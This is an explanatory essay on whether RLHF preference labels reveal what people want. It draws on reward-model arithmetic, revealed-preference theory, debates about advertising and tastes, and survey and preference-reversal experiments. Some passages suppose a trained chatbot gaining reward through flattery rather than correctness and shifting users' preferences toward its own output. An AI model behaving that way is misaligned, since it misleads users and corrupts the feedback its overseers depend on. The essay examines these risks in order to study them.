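# Whether human feedback reveals what people want when they are uncertain or persuadable

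## What a preference label is taken to show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer records each pick as a preference label, collects many of these labels, and trains the system to produce the kind of answers people pick. The method rests on the assumption that a label shows what the rater prefers, and that what people prefer is a fair guide to what is good for them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers debated versions of this assumption long before chatbots existed.

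Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The rater selects Answer A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over Answer B, which attributes the colour to light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it's basically just physics.

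The click shows at least that this person, asked this question on this occasion, picked A over B. It doesn't show that A is a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The rater may know some optics, or may only think that A sounds like someone who does. The difference hardly matters with this pair, because knowledge and a taste for technical words both favour A. It matters more with a pair from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, in which two chatbots each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and jokes about a three-second memory. There is no right answer, so a rater has only a preference to go on, if they have one.

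### What kind of preference, and a guide to what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. Other people can learn about it in two ways. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer in a survey, rating or comparison. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they prefer, if they choose what they most want. Economists developed the idea of revealed preference from 1938 onward to avoid making claims about mental states.

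A preference label has the form of a stated preference, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it as one in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. But a click is also behaviour, so the line between stated and revealed preference is not sharp. A user who gets two drafts from a chatbot and continues with one of them resembles a shopper. A paid rater doesn't, because the rater has no use for either answer and is following the developer's instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that paid raters mostly aren't expressing their own wants. They are answering questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, which calls for what the paper terms a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, one that a rater can make without wanting the response.

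That seems right about much paid rating, and it removes one worry, but the judge still has to have a standard and apply it steadily. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each rater could be consistent, and the developer would still be averaging answers to different questions.

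Then there is the matter of what a preference is supposed to be a guide to. The usual name for this standard is true utility, and it has three readings that people often run together:

- a stable ranking, meaning the order in which the person lastingly puts the options;
- a considered judgement, meaning the order they would put them in with full information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning;
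- wellbeing, meaning how well the person's life actually goes, for example how happy or satisfied they are.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan and gets two replies, one warm and one that lists the plan's flaws. She picks the warm one, which fits her stable preference for encouragement. If she had known how serious the flaws were, she would have picked the critical one. Which reply leaves her better off depends on what she does next. Each reading of her choice has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's wishes can be misinformed or self-defeating, that there is no easy way to work out anyone's ideally considered preferences, and that judging by happiness invites paternalism and may mean accepting arrangements in which people are content though oppressed.

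### From clicks to a reward

RLHF turns labels into behaviour in three steps. Raters first compare pairs of answers. Some interfaces let them say how much better one answer is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model altered to output one number, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

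The step from comparisons to numbers needs a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a reward r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 75 percent of labels favour A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90 percent share gives ln 9, or about 2.20. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between rewards.

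The reward model is trained to minimise its average penalty across the labels. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that won. With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is about 0.29 for a label favouring A and about 1.39 for a label favouring B. When three labels in four favour A, a gap of 1.10 gives the smallest average penalty, so that is the fitted value.

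Very different groups of raters can produce that 75 percent. Three quarters of them might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and pick it three times in four. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half have no view and choose at random, which gives 50 percent plus half of the remaining 50. The fitted difference is 1.10 in all three cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if one rater picks A in 75 percent of contexts, it is often defensible to call this a weak preference and train on it. They object that the same arithmetic applies to non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion on the matter) and to choices that depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

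### Three links that can fail separately

Between the click and a system that serves people well there are three links:

1. The answer reports a preference.
2. The preference tracks true utility.
3. Training leaves both unchanged: the finished system doesn't alter what people report or what they want.

If a rater finds the two goldfish poems equally dull and clicks one to get to the next task, the answer doesn't reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues give conditions under which answers reflect preferences well enough: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have views that persist, and the interface doesn't distort those views. They think many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, and the blue-sky pair surely does. Developers have seldom shown that their own tasks do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health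 AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on how far raters agreed.

For the woman with the business plan, a different link fails. Her label honestly reports a real preference, and she would give the same answer if asked again next month. But that preference is a poor guide to her considered judgement, and perhaps to her wellbeing, and measuring it more accurately would not make it a better one.

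The third link concerns what happens afterwards, when a chatbot talks to people and some of them go on to supply labels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most alignment methods treat the preferences they elicit as static, which is reasonable over short interactions but false over long ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of current fine-tuning. If talking to the system changes what people like, a high score at the end of training may mean that the system adapted to people's preferences or that their preferences shifted toward what it produces.

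### Two views of the rater

On the stable-preference view, people have lasting preferences, and their answers and choices are imperfect measures of them. People who hold this view accept that raters can be careless or inconsistent. They count it as noise around a real preference when a rater is tired, misreads the question or clicks the wrong button. The view has strong practical support. People can often tell which of two answers is better when they couldn't have written either, and random mistakes cancel out with enough labels. Where mistakes aren't random, statisticians can add terms for individual raters and items to the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who seems to have changed their mind may have learned something without changing their underlying preferences.

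On the manipulable-preference view, people's answers, and sometimes the preferences behind them, depend on how they are asked and who influences them. People can still have definite preferences on this view, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it would be too strong to call elicited preferences meaningless. But the view holds that on many questions, especially unfamiliar or value-laden ones, asking the question partly shapes the answer. Recent experiments lend this some support. For example, raters in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice that their preferences had been swapped. Tastes also seem to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the pleasures people outgrow after childhood, and ideas such as refining one's taste, which make little sense if tastes never change.

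Much of the disagreement is about what kind of error the labels contain. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is u + b + e, where u is the answer's true utility, b is whatever its tone, length or flattery adds, and e is random error. Averaging over many raters shrinks e but doesn't change b. Training then raises u + b, and if a flattering sentence is easier to produce than a correct one, much of the gain will be in b. On the stable-preference view, b is small, or a better statistical model can subtract it. On the manipulable-preference view, b may be large and the system being judged can influence it, and u may also change. The first view therefore supports collecting more labels and modeling error better, while the second supports changing how developers ask and limiting what the system can gain by influencing the rater.

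### When persuasion changes the answer

Influence is not always bad, though the word "manipulable" can suggest that it is. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to repair his old boiler or replace it. At first he would pick a reply that recommends repair, but after some conversation he picks one that recommends replacement. This could have happened in at least three ways.

- The chatbot told him, truly, that nobody makes the broken part any more.
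- The chatbot told him the same thing and it was false.
- The chatbot dwelt on how pleasant it is to own new things until he cared more about newness than he used to.

The preference label is identical in all three cases. If true information changed his answer, the label is a better guide than his first answer would have been, and a developer who insisted on his original preference would discard what he had learned. If a false belief changed it, he still wants a warm house at a low cost, but the label is now wrong about how to get one. A changed taste is harder to judge because there is no factual error to correct. If true utility means a stable ranking, he has had two rankings, and the definition doesn't determine which one counts. We could ask whether he would endorse the change on reflection or whether he is happier for it, but the answers may differ.

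*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence on advertising, campaigning and financial advice, similarly distinguishes persuasion that works through beliefs from persuasion that works in other ways. In a simple model where people update their beliefs rationally, access to persuasive messages cannot leave them worse off on average. If people are not rational in this way, or if persuasion works through emotion or changes their preferences, its effect on their welfare is much harder to evaluate.

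People fall short of the rational model. In a laboratory experiment that the survey describes, subjects guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Their guesses were 28 percent higher when the advisers earned more for high guesses than when the advisers earned more for accurate ones, even though the subjects knew about the incentive. In a field experiment, a South African lender randomly varied its letters to customers, and including a photograph of an attractive woman raised borrowing about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. The photograph carried no obvious information about the loan, but it may not have changed anyone's tastes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that such features can also work through attention and belief, which makes these effects hard to separate from a change in tastes.

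People are easier to persuade when they are uncertain. Among households that had never bought a new brand of yogurt, one more television advertisement a week was associated with as large a rise in purchases as a 10-cent price cut. Among households that had already tried it, the association was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study was not a randomised experiment, but we would expect this result if advertising works partly by telling people things they don't know. A rater judging an unfamiliar subject is in the same position as a household that has never tried the yogurt.

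Being uncertain is different from being manipulated. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. The rater with the two goldfish poems probably had no prior view on the genre, but nobody has manipulated her. She notices that one poem scans and the other is funny, decides that today she cares more about humor, and picks the funny one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often make ordinary decisions this way, evaluating the options by several standards, weighing those standards against one another where they can, and only then forming a preference. Her label carries some information about what she values, though she might weigh things differently tomorrow.

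Manipulation can also change a settled preference, as when years of advertising gradually weaken someone's taste for something. But a preference that a person is still forming is easy to manipulate, because it depends partly on what is salient, which someone else may control. When a person compares two chatbot answers, most of what is salient is text that the chatbot wrote.

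## Reading fixed tastes from choices, 1938 to 1977

Economists turned to revealed preference in 1938, after decades of trouble with the idea of utility. As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, the economists who founded modern consumer theory in the 1870s took utility to be a quantity of felt pleasure, which nobody could observe. In the 1930s their successors replaced this quantity with a ranking, which shows that a shopper prefers one basket of goods to another but not by how much.

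Paul Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. In his 1938 article he wrote that even the newest work showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had said that a shopper bought tea because it gave her more utility, but they knew that it did only because she bought it, so the explanation was circular. Rankings had the same problem. Economists drew curves joining the baskets that a shopper likes equally, and assumed that the curves had a certain shape. Samuelson objected that we can learn no more about this shape by introspection than we can about utility itself. If economists assume the shape because it leads to plausible purchases, the argument is circular again.

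Samuelson's remedy was to start from the purchases. He also had the practical aim of telling from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. The two aims are hard to reconcile, because a purchase shows that the buyer is better off only if she picks what is good for her.

### The weak axiom and Afriat's theorem

Under Samuelson's condition on choices, a person who buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B never buys B when she could afford A. Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

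Suppose basket A holds four coffees and two teas, and basket B holds two coffees and four teas. A shopper spends 10 dollars a week. The table shows a first week and two possible second weeks, with all amounts in dollars.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Second week, coffee dearer | 3 | 1 | 14 | 10 | B |
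| Second week, prices swapped | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | B |

In the first week she buys A although B would have cost less, which reveals that she prefers A. If coffee then goes up to 3 dollars, she buys B, but this doesn't contradict her earlier choice because she can no longer afford A. We can even conclude that the price rise has moved her to a basket she ranks lower, which is the kind of conclusion Samuelson wanted. If the prices swap instead, she buys B when A would have cost only 8 dollars. She has now chosen each basket over the other, which violates the axiom.

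She may have been careless, or she may have stopped liking coffee. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that testing whether tastes are consistent or stable requires assuming the other, so we can't tell from a violation which one has failed. Household spending records seldom contain violations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. When incomes rise every year, the new basket usually costs more than the household could have spent the year before, and then no contradiction can arise. Laboratory experiments that avoided this problem found substantial rates of violation.

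The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss a loop in which someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, covers loops of every length. It applies to a finite record of what someone bought and at what prices. If the record contains no loop in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one she bought, then some utility function fits it, meaning that no basket she could afford scored higher than the one she bought. The function can also be one that always scores more goods above fewer. Without that requirement, a function that gives every basket the same score would fit any record.

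To find such a function, we look for a score u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week (roughly, what an extra dollar was worth to her that week) so that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t)

When coffee gets more expensive, this puts B's score below A's by at least twice the first week's λ and at most four times the second week's. If both λs are 1, we can score B at 0 and A at 3. If both are 1,000, we can keep B at 0 and score A at 3,000. When the prices swap, the conditions require each basket to score lower than the other, so no numbers can satisfy them.

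The fitted function doesn't measure wellbeing, partly because 3 and 3,000 describe her purchases equally well, so neither number shows how much good the coffee did her. A reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has gaps of a definite size, but it also only summarises choices. More importantly, even the order of the scores need not match what is good for her. A smoker can buy cigarettes with perfect consistency, and an assistant can shop just as consistently from an employer's list. Jacobs cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman's observation that to infer a preference from a choice, we must assume that the chooser saw the options correctly. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of someone who would never take the biggest slice of cake but would be happy to be made to take it. She chooses a smaller slice out of politeness, so we would be wrong to conclude that she wants less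 cake.

### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

Afriat's theorem applies to a shopper's tastes wherever she got them. Milton Friedman defended economists' lack of interest in where tastes come from as a division of labour, in which psychologists would study how people form their wants and economists would trace the consequences. John Kenneth Galbraith thought economists avoided the question because looking into it would remove their grounds for believing that more production makes people better off.

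Galbraith made this case in *The Affluent Society* (1958, republished in 1998). He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots or orange squash. We would have every reason to help him get these things, however odd. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith objected to crediting production with satisfying a want that production had caused, not to frivolous or even immoral wants as such.

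He called this the dependence effect. It works passively when people want what their neighbours have, and actively when producers advertise. He concluded that we can't assume higher production makes people better off, since they may only have more wants to go with their additional goods. He thought that nobody needs to tell a hungry man he wants food, and that advertisers succeed only with people so far from physical need "that they do not already know what they want".

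Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961, in an essay that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He accepted Galbraith's premise and went further, arguing that our innate wants are probably only food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not, in Galbraith's phrase, original with himself. Schools try to give children a taste for literature and employ writers to help. If a producer's influence made a want worthless, pupils would gain nothing by learning to love poetry.

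Hayek's other objection was to the word "determine". Producers try to shape what people want, but each competes with the others and with everything else that influences the consumer, who still chooses among the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denied that any producer could. Even if each consumer heard from only one producer, he added, the example of other people would soon outweigh that producer's influence.

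Hayek seems right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its worth, but part of Galbraith's argument still holds. If a firm creates a want and then satisfies it, the sale is poor evidence that the customer has gained, because she might have been just as content without the want or the product. Our beliefs about novels lead us to think the Austen reader did gain, but her purchases would look the same if we were wrong. Hayek's second objection is a factual claim about markets. It depends on rivals and neighbours to offset any one influence, and someone who talks alone with a single chatbot has less exposure to both.

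### Stigler and Becker's account of persuasion

In the passages above, Hayek allows that tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), proposed to explain behavior without assuming that they do. They took the title to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, when people behave differently, the economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes. The stable-preference view of raters doesn't require a claim this strong, since raters could have lasting preferences that differ from person to person.

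The proposal is more plausible given Stigler and Becker's broad definition of price. In their model, people want market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce what they value, such as the enjoyment of music. The relevant price is the cost to a person of producing one more unit of enjoyment, which depends on knowledge and experience as well as on shop prices.

Alfred Marshall, a leading nineteenth-century economist, had used music to illustrate a change of taste, since the more good music a man hears, the more he is likely to want. Stigler and Becker reply that he has become better at listening. Suppose a beginner needs two hours at a concert to get as much enjoyment as a practised listener gets in half an hour. If an hour of either person's time is worth 20 dollars, that much enjoyment costs the beginner 40 dollars and the practised listener 10. The practised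 listener consumes more musical enjoyment because it is cheaper for him, while his liking for it relative to other things has not changed. Each hour of listening also makes later hours yield more enjoyment, so part of a young person's listening is an investment.

Experience has the opposite effect with heroin. The user wants euphoria, and past use makes each dose less effective. Suppose ten doses at first give him ten units of euphoria, but later each dose gives only half a unit, which doubles the price of euphoria. If he cuts back only to eight units, he needs sixteen doses. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. If he had cut back to four units, he would have needed only eight doses, and nobody would have called him an addict. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price produces addiction, rather than the reverse, as others had thought.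 They add that a user who correctly foresaw these effects would be worse off if someone stopped him from using heroin.

Critics found this hard to reconcile with addicts who check themselves into clinics. According to Jacobs, Becker replied in 1992 that a person who doesn't know how strongly he will become addicted can make a reasonable bet by starting, then regret it if he loses. That explains some unhappy addicts, but not people who misjudged the odds or who could see at every step that they were acting against their own long-term interest.

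Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way, and they quote Galbraith in order to oppose him. In their formula, the price of what the consumer wants is p/g, where p is the price of the product and g is how much of the wanted thing she believes each unit provides. An advertisement raises g. Suppose a woman wants a 60-dollar necklace for prestige. If she thinks it provides two units of prestige, she is paying 30 dollars a unit. If an advertisement convinces her that it provides three, she is paying 20, and she may now choose it over a fashionable coat, even though she wants prestige as much as before. Firms may therefore have more reason to advertise when the things they help people produce, such as prestige, face close competition. The usual theory implied the reverse.

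Stigler and Becker say that the consumer comes to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that she gets more from the product. If the advertisement was false, her purchase is a mistake even though her tastes are stable, so her choice is not a reliable guide to her welfare. Similarly, the lie about spare parts changed the beliefs of the man with the boiler, which fits the model easily. The talk about the pleasures of new things seems to have changed his tastes, but Stigler and Becker could say that he now expects a new boiler to give him more of an enjoyment he always wanted. On this account, all successful persuasion changes what someone knows or believes, and the remedy for bad persuasion is better information.

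### Whether any behaviour could refute it

Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis of fixed tastes "does not permit of direct proof" and that economists should choose between assuming fixed tastes and allowing tastes to change by seeing which approach explains more. They objected that appeals to changing tastes end the inquiry too soon. If economists say that bustles disappeared because tastes changed, they stop looking for a change in prices or incomes that might teach them something. Stigler and Becker explained habit as a way to save the effort of searching and deciding again, and fashion as a competition for social distinction.

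Assuming that tastes are fixed is sensible as advice, but it is unclear whether any behaviour could count against the assumption. A woman might go to the opera every month for twenty years and then lose all interest, even though her income and the ticket prices haven't changed. A defender of fixed tastes can say that her time has become more valuable, that her skill as a listener has decayed, or that something we can't observe has changed. Jacobs argues that with complicated enough preferences an economist can explain any sequence of decisions this way after the event. He quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening changes music's power to relax us and saying that it changes our taste for music. He also quotes Joel Sobel, who noted that the modeller is free to choose the skills, how they produce enjoyment and even what people ultimately want. Jacobs calls the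 approach "practically irrefutable" and sees it as no advance on the claim that preferences change arbitrarily.

That verdict is fair to the general thesis but a little harsh on the models based on it. Once an economist specifies how past consumption affects present enjoyment, and whether people foresee the effect, spending data can count against the model. Jacobs describes two such tests of whether people anticipate the growth of their own habits. British data suggested that they do, and American data suggested that they don't. But when a model fails, the economist can still replace it with another that assumes fixed tastes. The general claim that tastes change is no easier to refute, since someone who holds it can also explain any behavior.

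The choice between the two descriptions still matters in practice to a developer. Suppose a chatbot's users rate long answers higher in June than they did in January. They may have learned how to get more out of long answers, come to believe, wrongly, that length is a sign of accuracy, or acquired a taste for length. As with the boiler, the ratings alone don't show which. The developer could tell some users that length has nothing to do with accuracy and ask them to rate the same answers again. If the preference for length disappeared, a false belief would be the most likely explanation, provided that the new way of asking had not itself changed the ratings.

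## Experiments in which the question shapes the answer, 1964 to 2020

Rational choice theorists assume that asking in a different way does not change what people prefer. Someone who prefers A to B should rank A higher whether they pick between the two, put a price on each, or score each out of ten. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance, and from the late 1960s they found people violating it. Political scientists had already noticed that many people give different answers even when they are asked exactly the same question twice.

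### The same question two years later

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported the results of a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 90% of its members would have taken the same side both times.

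Answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If opinions had been drifting, they would have agreed less, so people changing their minds would not explain the pattern. Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion on a question and the rest have none and answer at random. Suppose 30 percent have a fixed opinion and 70 percent choose between two answers at random. On any two occasions, the 30 percent will repeat their answer, and so will half of the 70 percent by chance. That makes 65 percent, however long the gap.

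This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse thought fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds. Political scientists came to call the random answers non-attitudes.

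A vague question could produce the same pattern even if everyone had an opinion. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error came from vague questions and answer categories, and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency. The timing of the answers can't settle the matter. Suppose that everyone has a fixed opinion somewhere on a scale, and that each answer adds a fresh random error. The correlation between people's answers on two occasions is then

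variance of opinions / (variance of opinions + variance of errors)

If the variance of people's stable attitudes equals the variance of the random error in their answers, the correlation between answers in two interviews is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if the interviewers wait another two years. Converse's explanation, that some people answer as if tossing a coin, and Achen's, that the questions are vague, both predict that answers will change between interviews but that the correlation won't fall as the gap grows.

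The two explanations differ on whose answers should be unstable. Bad wording should make everyone's answers unstable, while missing opinions should be most common among people who know or care little about the subject. Researchers who compared people with more and less general political knowledge got mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), used a narrower test of knowledge. They checked whether people could say which candidate or party stood further to the left on the same issues they were asked their own views about.

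Freeder and colleagues began with 475 Americans interviewed in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for a single economic question and 0.61 for an average of four. Defenders of the view that people hold stable opinions had treated gains like this as evidence that the questions were noisy, but Freeder and colleagues object that averaging removes randomness from any source, including respondents who waver. When they split the sample by knowledge of the candidates' positions, the correlation was 0.88 for people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 for people who got all four wrong. Both groups had answered the same four questions, so the wording is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

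From this and several other surveys, Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Stable views aren't necessarily well considered, since some people may just learn their party's position and repeat it. Other researchers are more optimistic about the public. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* uses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and corrects for error differently. It reports surprisingly stable preferences among both sophisticated and unsophisticated people. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 76 percent of the variation in answers to the positions the questions were meant to measure, and 23 percent to random error.

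People may also fall somewhere between having an opinion and having none. Freeder and colleagues describe a theory by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman in which people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A man might care about both low taxes and good hospitals, and support a health programme just after visiting his mother in hospital. His answer will look like noise in a survey, even though it isn't random and he understood the question.

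### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Averaging over many people removes noise, but the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a kind of inconsistency that it doesn't remove. They predicted it from earlier work, demonstrated it in 1971, and then repeated it with gamblers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a typical pair of bets from the casino:

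- The P bet has an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The $ bet has a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

The two bets have the same expected value. The P bet's is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9 chips, and the $ bet's is (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9 chips. A chip was worth 25 cents, so each bet was worth 2.25 dollars on average.

Each gambler chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the bets about equally often, but about 88 percent put a higher price on the $ bet, including 87 percent of those who had chosen the P bet. If exactly half chose each bet, about 89 percent of those who had chosen the $ bet must have priced it higher. A gambler's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

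Simple carelessness doesn't explain this. If people had one ranking and sometimes made mistakes, we would expect a fair number of mistakes in both directions. But 87 percent of one group reversed themselves, compared with at most roughly 11 percent of the other.

The inconsistency can also cost money. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but prices it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14, and will trade at those prices. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 14 chips, lets her swap it for the P bet, and then buys the P bet back for 8. She has lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this to some of the people who stuck to their answers.

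Economists were suspicious, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the possibility that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid people according to their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in wealth, let people say they were indifferent, and checked whether sellers were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. The reversals persisted, and other economists then tried raising the stakes or putting the cash on the desk in front of the subject. Putting cash on the desk made reversals somewhat less frequent, but they were still common.

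Bargaining was a reasonable concern, since sellers do ask for more than they would accept. Collins and James (2015) note that experimenters usually get selling prices by a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The seller names a price for a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the seller is paid the offer; otherwise she keeps the bet and plays it. Naming too high a price can only make her miss offers she would have liked to take. Some theorists replied that this reasoning assumes people follow the standard theory of choice under risk in other respects, and that reversals might come from departures from that theory.

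### Why the price and the choice disagree

If a person chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, her preferences might be circular, or they might be orderly when she chooses while her prices reflect something else. In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a third option, a sum of cash between the person's two prices.

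The table shows the four possible results if the woman who asked 8 chips for the P bet and 14 for the $ bet chooses between each bet and 11 chips for certain.

| 11 chips or the P bet? | 11 chips or the $ bet? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 chips | $ bet | Her preferences run in a loop |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | She priced the $ bet too high |
| P bet | $ bet | She priced the P bet too low |
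| P bet | 11 chips | She did both |

In the top row, her preferences form a loop: she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to 11 chips, and 11 chips to the P bet. In the other rows, her choices are consistent with each other but not with her prices. Between 40 and 50 percent of responses in the experiment were reversals. Only 10 percent of these reversals were loops, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Later experiments with delayed payments found substantially more loops, so the split may vary. "Too high" here only means higher than her choices imply, not that her choices show her true preference and her prices are wrong.

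The proposed explanation is that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so someone pricing the $ bet starts from the 79 chips and adjusts downward, but not far enough. When choosing between the bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41 percent with cash prizes to 24 percent with prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two.

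Preference reversals also occur without gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74 percent took the earlier payment, but when asked for the smallest sum they would accept today in exchange for each, 75 percent named a higher sum for the later one.

Some of these experiments more closely resemble government decisions. In one problem that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. The experimenters inferred from these values which programme each person preferred, and only 4 percent favoured the one that saved more lives. In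 another experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 percent reversed their preference in this way.

Slovic thinks that a choice prompts people to look for a reason, such as "it saves more lives", while filling in a missing number makes them think about amounts. He groups rating scales with prices and missing numbers as ways of matching an option to a value, so the distinction matters to a developer deciding whether raters should compare answers or score them. Raters who care most about accuracy may give it more weight when choosing between two answers than when scoring each separately. The developer would then get two different rankings from the same honest raters, and collecting more labels of either kind would not show which ranking to use.

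Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences when asked, rather than looking them up on a "master list". He was mainly thinking of choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His conclusion still allows people to have some preferences before they are asked, such as for tea over coffee.

Noise may still contribute to reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took significantly longer over choices that led to a reversal, and people usually take longer over close decisions. The paper attributes the pattern to imprecise preferences combined with overpricing of the long shot. In this explanation, people have an underlying evaluation of each bet, but asking them for a price shifts their answer in a predictable direction.

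### Whether experience reveals a preference

Economists also argued that a person facing an unfamiliar bet in a laboratory is a poor test of a theory about markets, where people trade repeatedly, see what happens and lose money on their mistakes. Early experiments that let people trade the bets did little to stop the reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) and later Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic says that these conditions eradicated the reversals, while Collins and James say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced them.

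If reversals disappear, people may have worked out which bet they really preferred, or they may have learned to avoid inconsistent answers that lose them money. The woman with the two bets can stop her losses by changing either her prices to match her choice or her choice to match her prices.

Plott favoured the discovered preference hypothesis, which he set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have stable tastes but may not know them until they have tried things, and that with practice and feedback their choices come to reflect what they like. If so, early inconsistency in their choices is compatible with stable preferences.

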